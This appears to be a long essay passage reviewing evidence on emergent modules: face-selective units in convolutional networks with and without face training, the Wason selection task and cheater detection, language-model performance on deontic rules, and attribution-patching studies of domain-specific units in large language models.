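In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed pictures containing faces from ImageNet's 1,281,167 training pictures. They first used a detection program to filter the pictures. Two people then checked the rest, and the researchers discarded any picture in which either person saw a face, including the faces of monkeys, cartoon characters and artefacts. They also dropped every class that had lost more than about half of its pictures. This left 662,619 pictures in 736 classes.

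Xu and colleagues trained an AlexNet on these pictures and compared it with a standard AlexNet trained on the full set. Neither network had been trained to recognise faces, so the researchers froze the convolutional layers of each and trained new classifiers on top. One sorted pictures into 204 object categories and one face category, and another assigned photographs of faces to 133 people. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ResNet-18, a more modern architecture.

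| Task | AlexNet, full data | AlexNet, no faces | ResNet-18, full data | ResNet-18, no faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a face as a face | 93.9% | 86.5% | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| Naming the right person out of 133 | 65.9% | 69.3% | 59.8% | 65.3% |

The networks trained without faces were a little worse at recognising that something was a face and slightly better at telling people apart. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the standard AlexNet's activations for different faces are close together and far from those for objects, which makes faces easy to separate from objects but hard to separate from one another. When the network is trained without faces, its activations for different faces are further apart and closer to those for objects.

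These scores exaggerate what the networks could do without experience of faces, because the classifier for the 133 people was trained on 250 photographs of each, or 33,250 in all. It also had about 177 million weights between the last convolutional layer and its own hidden layer, so it could learn a lot by itself. The experiment does show that a classifier can learn to recognise faces using features learned from images of dogs, cars and furniture.

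Xu and colleagues then looked for a face module in the last convolutional layer, which has 256 filters. They averaged each filter's activation over all positions in the picture. A filter counted as face-selective if faces activated it more than any of the 204 kinds of object did, by a statistically significant margin. They found four such filters in the standard AlexNet and two in the AlexNet trained without faces. Five more networks trained without faces had one or two each.

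The strength of the preference differed much more than the number of filters. Dividing a filter's response to faces by its response to the runner-up gave 3.63 on average in the standard network and only 1.29 in the other. Xu and colleagues also measured how widely each filter responded over all n categories:

S = (Σᵢ rᵢ / n)² / (Σᵢ rᵢ² / n)

where rᵢ is the response to category i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A filter that responds equally to everything has S = 1, and one that responds to a single category out of 205 has S = 1/205, or about 0.005. The average was 0.25 with faces in the training data and 0.71 without them. A filter with a value of 0.71 responds to nearly everything and has a slight lean towards faces.

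Calling these two face-selective filters a module goes beyond the evidence. Xu and colleagues report no experiment that removed them, so the filters might play no part in recognising anything. Two is also an unremarkable number, because every filter responds most to some category, and 256 filters divided evenly among 205 categories would give each category 1.25. Xu and colleagues used bowling pins, another category missing from the training classes, to compare how the networks represent unfamiliar things. A search for filters selective for bowling pins would have shown whether two is unusually many.

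Xu and colleagues take their result as evidence against an innate face mechanism, because a network has no genes and therefore, they argue, no predisposition towards faces. On this view, general experience with objects produced a rudimentary face module, which experience with faces then refined. However, they did not compare the trained network with the same network before training. If random weights already produce a slight preference for faces, the one they found may not have come from the pictures of objects.

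### Networks with no training

Some units in networks with random weights respond a little more strongly to faces than to other images. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) set the weights of AlexNet's convolutional layers randomly and did not train the network. They then gave it 200 pictures each of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They treated each filter at each position as a separate unit, so the last convolutional layer had 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to each of the other categories, at a significance level of 0.001.

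On average, 250 units in each of 100 random networks passed this test, about 0.6% of the layer. Baek and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, but units with no real preference would pass fewer than 22 times in 43,264. The first two layers had almost no face-selective units, so the effect needs several layers of processing. They measured its strength with a face-selectivity index,

FSI = (R_face − R_nonface) / √((σ²_face + σ²_nonface) / 2)

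where each R is the unit's average response and each σ² the variance of its responses. An index of 0 means no preference. The index was similar on average to that of 158 face-selective cells recorded in monkeys, though a test comparing the whole distributions did find a difference. Scrambling the faces lowered the units' responses. When the researchers built up a picture from bright and dark blobs according to how strongly a unit responded to them, the result looked roughly like a face.

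A simplified calculation makes this less mysterious. Suppose a unit takes in a list z of n activations from the layer below and multiplies it by random weights w, each with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Let Δ be the difference between the average z for faces and the average z for other pictures. The unit's input then differs between the two by w · Δ on average. Over many random units this quantity has a bell-shaped distribution around 0, with standard deviation |Δ|/√n. Within one category, the unit's input varies from picture to picture by roughly √(V/n), where V is the total variance of z within the category. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the unit's selectivity d, and n cancels out:

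d ~ Normal(0, |Δ|²/V)

Half of the units therefore respond more to faces and half respond less, with a few at the extremes. The number at the extremes depends on how tightly the faces cluster relative to their distance from everything else. If |Δ|/√V is 0.25, about 2.3% of units have an index above 0.5. If it is half as large, 0.003% do, which is about one unit in a layer of 43,264. The calculation ignores the step that turns negative sums into zero, but it fits what Baek and colleagues observed. The size of the weights also cancels out, and the number of face units hardly changed when Baek and colleagues varied their size from 5% to 200% of the standard value.

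Face pictures cluster well because they have a simple and constant layout. Other categories with such a layout should therefore have selective units too, and Baek and colleagues found them. In the sample they examined most closely, 465 units preferred faces and 772 preferred horns. Among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they found selective units for 39, including the gazania, a round, daisy-like flower. Classes that clustered more tightly tended to have more units (a correlation of 0.59), and classes below a certain level of clustering had none.

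Nothing in a random network has learned to use these units. They are like unit A in the toy network, which had the strongest preference for faces but no effect on the answer. To test whether the units carry usable information, Baek and colleagues trained a support vector machine classifier to tell faces from other pictures by the units' activations. It did almost as well with the 465 face units as with all 43,264 units. But it did about equally well with units that preferred horns, flowers, chairs or hands, since a low response from a horn unit, for example, also helps identify a face. It failed only with units that had no preference. The face units are therefore sufficient for the task but apparently not necessary, and the classifier had to learn from labelled faces how to interpret their responses.

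Random filters can separate a face from a horn, but they help little in recognising whose face it is or what expression it shows. *Challenging the Classical View* reports a test in which a classifier on top of an untrained network learned people's identities and facial expressions from two camera angles, then tried to recognise them from a third. Its accuracy was 6% to 14% for identity, depending on the layer, and about 16% for expression, which was close to guessing.

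There is also some doubt about how robust the random units are. Baek and colleagues found that their units preferred faces in several new sets of photographs, whereas Prince and colleagues found that preferences in a random network did not carry over to new pictures. The two groups used different layers and criteria. Prince and colleagues also changed the pictures of objects as well as the faces, and a preference that arises by chance could easily depend on which objects the faces are compared with.

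The untrained network is also a useful baseline for claims about modules in language models, such as those in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). It is useful, too, for judging the concepts that researchers extract with sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations as a few items from a long learned list.

Baek and colleagues next trained their networks on three versions of ImageNet: 500 classes with no recognisable faces, the ordinary 1,000 classes, and the ordinary classes plus a class of faces. Training without faces made the face units less selective than they were before training, and a classifier using their responses became worse at detecting faces. Adding the face class increased the units' selectivity and improved detection. But the added pictures were the face images used elsewhere in the study, so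 training on that kind of picture may account for part of the gain.

The number of face units fell in every case, from 4,267 before training to 2,452 after training without faces and 3,585 after training with the face class. Baek and colleagues suggest that training sharpens the units with a strong preference for faces and prunes those with a weak one. That is plausible, but counts and averages cannot confirm it, because the face units at the end could be different units from those at the start. Checking this would require following individual units through training.

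Baek and colleagues also found that ordinary ImageNet training, which includes many incidental faces, lowered selectivity, yet Xu and colleagues found their strongest face filters in a network with just this training. The most likely explanation is that one study averaged responses over all positions and the other measured them at a single position. The same difference may explain a disagreement about upside-down faces. People recognise these poorly, and psychologists often treat the effect as a sign of specialised face processing. The AlexNet that Xu and colleagues trained without faces responded about equally to upright and inverted faces, while the random units of Baek and colleagues responded less to inverted ones. If untrained units show the effect, it cannot be a reliable sign of expertise.

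### Monkeys, infants and Pokémon players

The closest animal counterpart to a network trained without faces is a group of macaques that Arcaro and colleagues raised for a study published in 2017. According to the researchers' later account, *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, they cared for the monkeys from birth while wearing masks that hid their faces but left their hands and bodies visible. Dividers blocked the view of other monkeys. After a year, brain scans showed no face domains, the patches of inferior temporal cortex where responses to faces predominate. Domains for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in their usual places. The monkeys later saw faces, but their face-selective regions never became as strong as those of normally reared animals.

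This is hard to reconcile with a face module that develops by itself. Even if the module exists at birth and withers without use, as a nativist could reply, it still needs experience of faces. Other findings favour the nativist more. Xu and colleagues note that the deprived monkeys still had weak and variable responses to faces in the region where the domains normally lie. They also cite Sugita (2008), whose monkeys grew up without seeing faces but could still tell faces from objects and from one another. As in the networks trained without faces, the ability to distinguish faces survived better than the specialisation for them. Either a small inborn contribution or general visual learning would explain this, and these experiments cannot separate the two because the monkeys had both.

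Evidence from infants is similarly mixed. Baek and colleagues cite Livingstone and colleagues (2017), who scanned infant monkeys and found a region broadly tuned to faces at about one month, in the same place as in adults. Robust selectivity took about a year to appear. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, monkeys have no face domains at birth, so a month of looking at faces could have produced the early tuning. The constant location is easier to explain if the face region is innate, although inborn wiring could fix the location without containing anything about faces.

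Newborn humans prefer to look at face-like patterns, which suggests some inborn bias, but the strength of their preference for their mother's face depends on how much they have seen it. A small bias could lead infants to look at faces more often and so learn from them, much as a commenter in the forum thread supposed. Baek and colleagues point out that adults blind from birth also have face-selective brain regions, which is the hardest fact for a purely visual account of learning to explain. These adults do know faces by touch, so their face selectivity could still come from experience.

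Evolution cannot have prepared anyone for Pokémon. Gomez, Barnett and Grill-Spector (2019) studied adults who had played the games heavily as children, and argued that eccentricity, the distance of an image from the centre of gaze, drives the organisation of the visual cortex. For those who think face selectivity is learned, the study shows that years of practice with a new category change the brain just as faces do. Nativists can point out that a map of the visual field has to exist first, and Baek and colleagues mention signs of a rough one early in life. But an innate map is a far weaker form of innateness than an innate face module. It would determine where in the cortex experience has its effect, and the categories would still depend on the child's surroundings.

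### Separating data, architecture and starting weights

The training data explain the largest differences between the networks. Face filters had a far weaker preference for faces when the training pictures contained none. But the faces do not need labels, since Prince and colleagues obtained strongly selective units by training a network only to tell pictures apart. Dobs and colleagues also trained their networks with people's names, and those networks divided further, into separate systems.

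The architecture makes a weak preference for faces almost inevitable. Several layers of filters, whatever their weights, will represent similar-looking pictures similarly, and because faces look so alike, some units will respond to them slightly more than to other categories. This tendency is built in, but the horn units show that it isn't specific to faces. The evidence on architecture is also more limited than the evidence on data, because AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-18 are all convolutional networks.

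The random starting weights determine which units in an untrained network respond preferentially to faces, but the presence of a few hundred such units is predictable. Baek and colleagues found some at every scale of weights they tried. It is still unknown whether these chance preferences determine which units respond preferentially to faces after training.

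## The Wason card task and the supposed cheater-detection module

The cheater-detection module that Yudkowsky cited is a supposed mental mechanism for detecting people who take a benefit without meeting the conditions for it. It would be part of reasoning rather than vision. Most of the evidence for it comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966, which language models can now attempt.

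### Four cards and a rule

Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The task is to name the cards one must turn over to find out whether any of the four breaks the rule.

The answer is E and 7. Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, and E could have an odd number behind it, while 7 could have a vowel. K and 4 can't break the rule, because it allows any number behind a consonant and any letter behind an even number. Most people choose E alone or E and 4. *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* (Seals and Shalin, 2023) puts typical human accuracy on such rules at 10% to 20%.

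In another version of the task, each card stands for a person in a bar, with the person's drink on one side and age on the other. The visible sides are beer, Coke, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 20. More than 70% of people correctly choose the beer and the 16-year-old. Yet this rule has the same form as the earlier one, "if P, then Q", and the cards to turn over are again P and not-Q.

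### Cosmides's case for an evolved module

Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, explained the difference through evolution. Trading favours benefits an individual only if the other side returns them, so natural selection would remove a tendency to trade without being able to spot cheaters. Cosmides argued that the human mind should therefore contain a procedure dedicated to exchanges. It would identify the benefit and what must be given in return, then check anyone who has taken the benefit and anyone who has not given what is due.

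The drinking rule is weak evidence for this because it is familiar, and people may simply remember an underage drinker. Cosmides therefore invented rules for fictitious cultures, such as that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, the root was a rationed benefit and the tattoo was the requirement for getting it. In another, the same rule was only a description: tattooed men lived in a different place and perhaps just ate what was available there. Readers had to look for violations in both versions.

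Of 24 Harvard students, 75% chose the correct cards, P and not-Q, when the rule was an exchange, and 21% did when it was a description. For a familiar rule about transport, 46% chose correctly. In a second experiment, which used private deals instead of laws, 71% chose correctly for the exchange and 25% for the description.

These results could still mean that exchanges help people to reason logically. To rule this out, Cosmides switched the two halves of the rule, which changes the logically correct cards but not the possible cheaters:

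| Card | "If you take the benefit, you pay the cost" | "If you pay the cost, you take the benefit" | Possible cheater? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit taken | P | Q | yes |
| Benefit not taken | not-P | not-Q | no |
| Cost paid | Q | P | no |
| Cost not paid | not-Q | not-P | yes |

Someone who reasons logically about the switched rule turns over the cards for a person who paid and a person who took nothing, neither of whom can have cheated. In two further experiments with 48 students in total, 67% and 75% chose the two possible cheaters instead, and only one student gave the logical answer. This is the best evidence in the paper because neither better logic nor familiarity can explain it.

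The case that the procedure evolved is weaker than the case that it is specialised. Cosmides acknowledged that her experiments did not test where the procedure comes from, and she argued for its evolution on grounds of plausibility. Her students handled the strange exchanges about as well as a similar group handled the drinking rule (78%), as one would expect if the procedure doesn't depend on familiar examples. She also argued that a general learner would have no single standard of error that fits every domain, and that its mistakes would have harmed our ancestors. But she allowed that inborn, specialised learning mechanisms might build the procedure from experience, so her theory doesn't require a finished module at birth.

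### Permissions, relevance and the replies

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed in 1985 that people learn general schemas for permissions from everyday life. As Cosmides describes it, their permission schema has four rules:

1. If someone takes the action, they must meet the precondition.
2. If someone does not take the action, they need not meet it.
3. If someone meets the precondition, they may take the action.
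4. If someone does not meet the precondition, they must not take the action.

Rule 1 applies to the person drinking beer and rule 4 to the 16-year-old. The other two rules cover only what people may do or need not do, so nobody can break them. The schema therefore gives the right answer for the bar without formal logic or any notion of cheating. In one of Cheng and Holyoak's experiments, 61% of people solved the task when the rule was a permission that mentioned only an "action A" and a "precondition P", compared with 19% when the rule was about letters and numbers.

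Cosmides replied that these permissions were really exchanges, because people only bother to permit things that someone wants. This makes her theory hard to refute, because almost any permission can then count as a benefit. But she also ran a fairer test. The rule was that students assigned to Grover High School must live in Grover City. In one story, the school was better than the alternative and living in the city was a cost. In the other, the rule helped the school board plan how many teachers to send to each school. The exchange version was solved by 75% of students and the planning version by 30%. With the cassava rule and another like it, the figures were 80% and 45%. For switched versions, 65% and 80% of students chose the possible cheaters in the exchanges, against 0% and 10% in the other permissions.

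So costs and benefits make a large difference, and Cheng and Holyoak's schema looks too broad. However, the stories about exchanges also suggested that someone might have cheated on purpose, while the others suggested that someone might have made a mistake. A child could also learn a narrower schema that covers only exchanges, since children get plenty of practice with bargains, chores and treats.

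Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued instead in 1995 that people choose the cards that seem relevant once they have understood the rule, and hardly reason about the cards. A card is relevant if it offers a large gain in information for little mental effort. A rule about vowels brings to mind vowels with even numbers, so people choose E and 4. A rule about drinking brings to mind underage drinkers, so people choose the beer and the 16-year-old. On this account, descriptive rules should also become easy if the story makes the exception stand out. The account can also explain the results with switched rules, because a story about rationed cassava root makes the man who eats it without a tattoo stand out, whichever half of the rule comes first.

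The wording of the rules also matters. *A cheater-detection module?* contrasts descriptive rules of the form "If P, then Q", with which people usually fail the task, with rules that state what must be done, with which they solve it. But the word "must" cannot be the whole explanation, because one of Cosmides's exchange rules lacked it and was about as easy as the others, while the planning rule for schools contained it and was hard.

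Nativists have since narrowed the claim further. Cosmides and her colleagues, in the National Academies' *In the Light of Evolution* (2010), report that people don't reliably look for violations of an exchange rule when these would be accidental, would not benefit the violator or would be difficult to commit. A general permission schema doesn't predict this. Relevance might, since an innocent mistake is less interesting than a theft. The UCSB Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Reasoning about Social Exchange* adds that the brain handles reasoning about exchange separately from other reasoning, but this could also be true of a learned skill.

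*Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?* concludes that nobody has yet properly tested the hypothesis, because researchers have relied almost entirely on the four-card task. That seems fair if the hypothesis is that the cheater-detection procedure evolved. But Cosmides's experiments also test what people look for, and the results support her on that point.

### Language models on the same task

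A language model starts with no built-in cheater detector and learns mostly by predicting the next piece of text. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used such models to study whether learning alone could produce content effects, which are differences in accuracy between problems with the same logic but different subject matter. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. Because descriptions of the classic problems are common online, the researchers wrote new ones: 12 with realistic rules, 12 with arbitrary rules and 12 with nonsense words. People and models had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess had a one in six chance of being correct.

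All five models did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, although for two of them the difference was only marginally significant. The people, who were recruited online, did surprisingly badly and were not significantly above chance overall. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, and only on realistic rules. When they made mistakes, people tended to choose the cards that the rule mentions, while the models more often chose a card the rule doesn't apply to, such as the Coke.

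Some of the realistic rules did not involve cheating, such as one requiring gardeners to fertilise flowers and another requiring equipment with an engine to have fuel. Lampinen and colleagues also found content effects in syllogisms, which a cheater detector would not explain. Both people and models tended to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion was believable. The researchers suggest that one general explanation might cover all these effects, including the one that Cosmides attributed to evolution.

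Seals and Shalin came closer to Cosmides's design. Their four main models, with about 7 billion weights each, solved roughly 30% of problems with social rules, which was better than on realistic non-social rules but far below the human figure of 70%. Familiarity made no detectable difference. Switching the social rules lowered accuracy considerably, as it does in people. But accuracy counts only the logical answer, so the lower score doesn't show whether the models chose the two possible cheaters, as a cheater detector would, or chose other wrong cards, as a confused model might.

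Newer models are much better at the task, and the content effect has survived. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave nine open-weight models 80 descriptive rules and 80 deontic ones, which state an obligation or a prohibition. An answer counted only if the model chose both correct cards and no others. These are the results for six of the models without worked examples:

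| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 98.8% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2% | 21.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% |

Every model scored 5 to 45 percentage points higher on deontic rules than on descriptive ones under every type of prompt. Asking Llama to reason step by step widened its gap, raising its deontic score to 83.8% and lowering its descriptive score to 45%.

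The models could be responding to plausibility rather than obligation, because Abe and colleagues paired the halves of their descriptive rules arbitrarily, whereas the deontic rules made ordinary sense. Deontic rules also don't have to involve exchange. One example requires a nurse to wear gloves if there is blood, and a nurse without gloves isn't cheating anybody. The results therefore fit Cheng and Holyoak's account, based on permissions, better than Cosmides's, based on exchanges.

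The models also showed matching bias, the human tendency to choose whatever the rule mentions and ignore the word "not". If the rule says that a vowel must *not* have an even number behind it, the 4 becomes a correct choice, and people who choose it by matching are right by luck. The smaller gpt-oss-20b showed a similar pattern. On deontic rules, it chose the correct card for the second half of the rule 55% of the time when the rule had no negation and 95% of the time when that half contained a "not".

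### From models back to people

The language models have no built-in cheater-detection module but can still do better on social and deontic rules than on arbitrary ones, so people's better performance on the drinking rule does not require such a module. The models have not yet reproduced Cosmides's strongest result, that people choose possible cheaters on unfamiliar switched rules, so the argument from that result is still largely intact.

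How much the models weaken the case for a human module depends on how likely the human pattern would be without one. Bayes' rule gives

odds of a module after the evidence = odds before × P(pattern | module) / P(pattern | no module)

Suppose someone gives the pattern a probability of 0.9 if people have a cheater-detection module and 0.1 if they don't. Seeing the pattern then multiplies the odds of a module by nine. If results from language models convince this person that ordinary learning often produces the pattern, and the 0.1 rises to 0.6, the factor falls to 1.5. These numbers are invented, but they show how an observation can become much weaker evidence for a module without becoming evidence against one.

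A nativist has good reasons not to raise the 0.1 that far. Language models read vastly more text than any child hears, and people wrote that text. If humans have an inborn cheater detector, their laws, novels and arguments will reflect it, and a model could learn the pattern from them. Human writing could look the same if people learn to detect cheaters, so the models' success is expected either way and is little evidence for either view.

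Lampinen and colleagues raise the possibility that the models copied human habits of reasoning. The models may instead have arrived at similar habits because these help to predict text about a mostly believable world. That would be worse for the nativist, since the pattern could then arise without a human example. But copying would not support the case for a built-in module either, because children also learn from the people around them.

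Lampinen and colleagues propose changing the training data to find out which of its features produce the effects. For cheater detection, the equivalent of removing faces from ImageNet would be to train a model on text without exchanges, then test which cards it chooses for switched rules from newly invented cultures. Removing exchanges from text would be far harder than filtering photographs, because prices, promises, debts and favours appear in almost everything people write.

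## Language and reasoning in large language models

The card tasks test a language model by its answers, so they cannot show whether the model handles social rules with separate units or with the same units it uses for arithmetic. Han and colleagues looked for such divisions inside six language models and compared them with those that neuroscientists find in the human brain.

Brain imaging suggests that high-level thought depends on several networks. A language network handles words and grammar. The "multiple demand" network is active in mathematics, logic and reading computer code. Two others support reasoning about other people's minds and about physical events. Brain injuries also suggest that language and reasoning are separate, since damage to the language regions of the left hemisphere can ruin a person's language while leaving formal reasoning intact.

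The builders of the six models reserved no units for grammar or physics. They chose a transformer architecture and trained each model mainly to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Any division of labour between grammar and reasoning must therefore come from training or from some general property of the architecture.

### Forty-six tasks made of pairs

The models have between 24 and 123 billion weights and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. All are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests. Han and colleagues gave them 46 tasks, each made of minimal pairs. The two prompts in a pair differ in one detail that changes the right answer.

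| Domain | Tasks | Original prompt | Alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | The keys on the table … (are) | The key on the table … (is) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 = (3) | 130 − 129 = (1) |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A torch shines on charcoal (absorbs) | A torch shines on a steel blade (reflects) |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition (joyful) | Ali lost the competition (sad) |

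A model passes a pair only if it prefers the right continuation for both prompts, so guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The researchers used a task with a given model only if the model passed at least 60% of the task's pairs. Average scores were similar in the four domains, from 81% to 85%, so one domain is unlikely to look special merely because it is harder. The social tasks cover emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and norms, but none is a cheater-detection test like the one Cosmides used.

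### Attribution patching

The units in this study belong to the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every position in the text separately. Llama has 80 layers with 28,672 such units each, or about 2.3 million in total. One could measure how much a unit matters for "keys … are" by running the prompt, replacing that unit's activation with the value it has for "key", and seeing how far the answer shifts. Testing every unit this way would take about 2.3 million runs for every pair.

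Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together, using the same calculus as training. The score of unit i is

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ_original − zᵢ_alternative) · ∂M/∂zᵢ

where zᵢ_original and zᵢ_alternative are the unit's activations on the two prompts. M is the model's score for the original answer ("are") minus its score for the alternative answer ("is"). The last factor, the gradient, is the rate at which M changes when the unit's activation changes slightly. If a unit has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and M rises by 0.4 for each extra unit of activation, its attribution is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Swapping in its "key" activation should lower M by about that much. The estimate assumes that M changes in a straight line over the whole distance, which is only roughly true.

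The toy network from the beginning shows what the two factors do. If the face is the original picture and the car is the alternative, M is the face score minus the car score, (B + D) − (C + D), which equals B − C. Unit A has the largest difference in activation, 10, but M doesn't depend on it, so its attribution is 10 × 0 = 0. Units B and C each get 6. Attribution improves on selectivity here, because selectivity would have ranked A first.

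Unit D also gets 0, because it outputs 4 for both pictures and adds the same amount to both scores. But without D, the network can't detect either faces or cars. Attribution patching finds the units that carry the difference between two versions of a problem, so it misses units that both versions need equally. A mechanism for reading any question could serve all 46 tasks without appearing in the results, so the method may make a model look more divided than it is.

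Han and colleagues calculated the scores at the last position before the answer, summed them over all pairs in a task, and kept the top 0.1% of units. That left 1,311 to 2,523 units per task, depending on the model.

### Overlap between tasks

To compare two tasks, the researchers divided the number of units on both lists by the number on at least one of them. This is the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

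If two lists of 1,000 units share 229, together they contain 2,000 − 229 = 1,771 different units, and J is 229/1,771, or 12.9%. That was the average J for two tasks from the same domain. For tasks from different domains, the average was 3.0%, which corresponds to about 58 shared units out of 1,000.

Two random lists of 1,000 units drawn from a million would share one unit on average, so even the lists for arithmetic and emotion tasks share dozens of times more units than expected by chance. The lists are better described as "largely distinct" than as "separate".

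| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on the domain's other tasks | Accuracy lost on other domains' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

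The last two columns come from the ablation experiment described below. The overlap was significantly higher within domains than across them in all four cases, and the pattern held in each of the six models individually. The units for the reasoning domains were mostly side by side in the middle and late layers. Only the language units were also common in early layers, which would make sense if the model processes the grammar of a problem before reasoning about it.

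The finding for language fits *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), whose title gives its main result. However, three of Han's eight language tasks are variations on matching "this" or "these" to a noun. A wide range of grammar tasks would be a stronger test of a language module than several kinds of agreement.

Formal reasoning dominates the overall averages in the same way. Its 20 tasks, nine of which are arithmetic, account for 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks from the same domain.

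### Ablation across tasks

Attribution is an estimate, so Han and colleagues also intervened on the units. They took the top 0.1% of units for one task and, while the model worked on a different task, replaced each unit's activation with the one it would have had on the alternative version of the problem. For a question about keys, the selected units received their values for a single key, while the rest of the model still processed the plural.

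Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. Formal reasoning again raises the same-domain average, which is about 14 points for the other three domains together. Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation, because disabling the units for either one greatly reduces accuracy in its own domain and has little effect on the others. The result for social reasoning goes in the same direction but is not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

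Another test used an open-ended question about how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept cool. With the language units set to zero, the Qwen model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. With the physical units set to zero, it wrote correct English but drew wrong conclusions. This is only one example, and it required setting the top 5% of units to zero instead of the top 0.1%.

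The size of the losses depends heavily on what replaces the activations. Han and colleagues compared three methods on one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The figures are points of accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain:

| Domain | Value from the alternative prompt | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
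| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The first method removes information and also feeds the model evidence for the wrong answer, as the researchers point out. They prefer it because setting units to zero or to their average can push a model into states that never occur in normal use, which could cause damage unrelated to what the units do. That is a good reason, but the test of a functional module is removal, and removing these units has modest effects. Averaging out the units for one physical task lowers scores on the other physical tasks by less than two points. The effects are still selective, since averaging and zeroing lower scores in other domains by less than one point. So these units do belong more to one domain than to the others, but the model can mostly do the tasks without them.

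### How well the controls work

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary. Social problems mention people and feelings, and physical ones mention objects and materials, so a model might group the tasks by topic without any specialised reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks first by overlap of units and then by similarity of the prompts. They scored how well each grouping matched their four domains, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Overlap of units scored 0.78. The best measure of prompt similarity, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39, and a count of shared words scored 0.12.

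Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after controlling for similarity, but the coefficient was only 0.14 with the sentence measure, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with three cruder ones. Much of the effect therefore seems to be related to what the sentences are about, and a better measure of meaning might account for more of it.

The layout of the prompts is another possible cause. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. Units that help copy the format of an answer could appear on all of these lists, which might be why physical reasoning overlaps most with other domains. Layout cannot explain everything, because arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words used the same units.

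GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million weights, served as a further control. It passed 77% of the language pairs but under 10% of the pairs in each reasoning domain, mostly because it gave the same answer to both prompts. It showed some grouping of tasks, nearly all of it from language, so the prompts and the method don't automatically produce four domains. But attribution patching has little to measure when a model's answer barely changes between prompts, so GPT-2 might fail to show the reasoning domains however it is organised internally. An untrained copy of one of the six models would be a useful additional control, as an untrained network was for faces.

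The choice of threshold matters more than the statistical tests suggest. With the top 0.05% of units, overlap within domains is 5.4 times the overlap across them. With the top 5%, it is only 1.4 times (14.1% against 10.2%), although the difference is still significant. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because larger sets of units always overlap more. But in Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top 5% of units for a task lowered accuracy by 16.6 points on tasks in other domains and by 43.0 points on tasks in the same domain. Each domain has a small core of specialised units and many others that it shares with other domains.

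### Other ways of finding the units

Unlike attribution patching, which starts from an answer, the method in an earlier study, *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), starts from activations alone. It adapts the "localizer" that neuroscientists use to find the language network in a person's brain. A localizer compares responses under two conditions, typically reading sentences and reading lists of made-up words, and picks out whatever responds more to the first. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method found language units whose ablation significantly impaired linguistic tasks, but that results were mixed when AlKhamissi's group extended it to reasoning.

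The mixed results could mean that reasoning is less localized than language, but the method could also explain them. A localizer measures selectivity, and a unit can respond strongly to arithmetic without influencing the answer, like unit A in the toy network. Contrasts for reasoning are also harder to design, because a hard sum and an easy one differ in length and in the size of the numbers as well as in the reasoning they need. Han's clearer results for reasoning suggest that the method explains at least part of the difference.

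Units that seem to specialise in one language, such as French, illustrate the same problem. According to *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), Tang and colleagues (2024) identified such units by their activations and reported that switching them off made the model worse at that language. But Le and Li (2026) intervened on units chosen the same way and found almost no language-specific effect.

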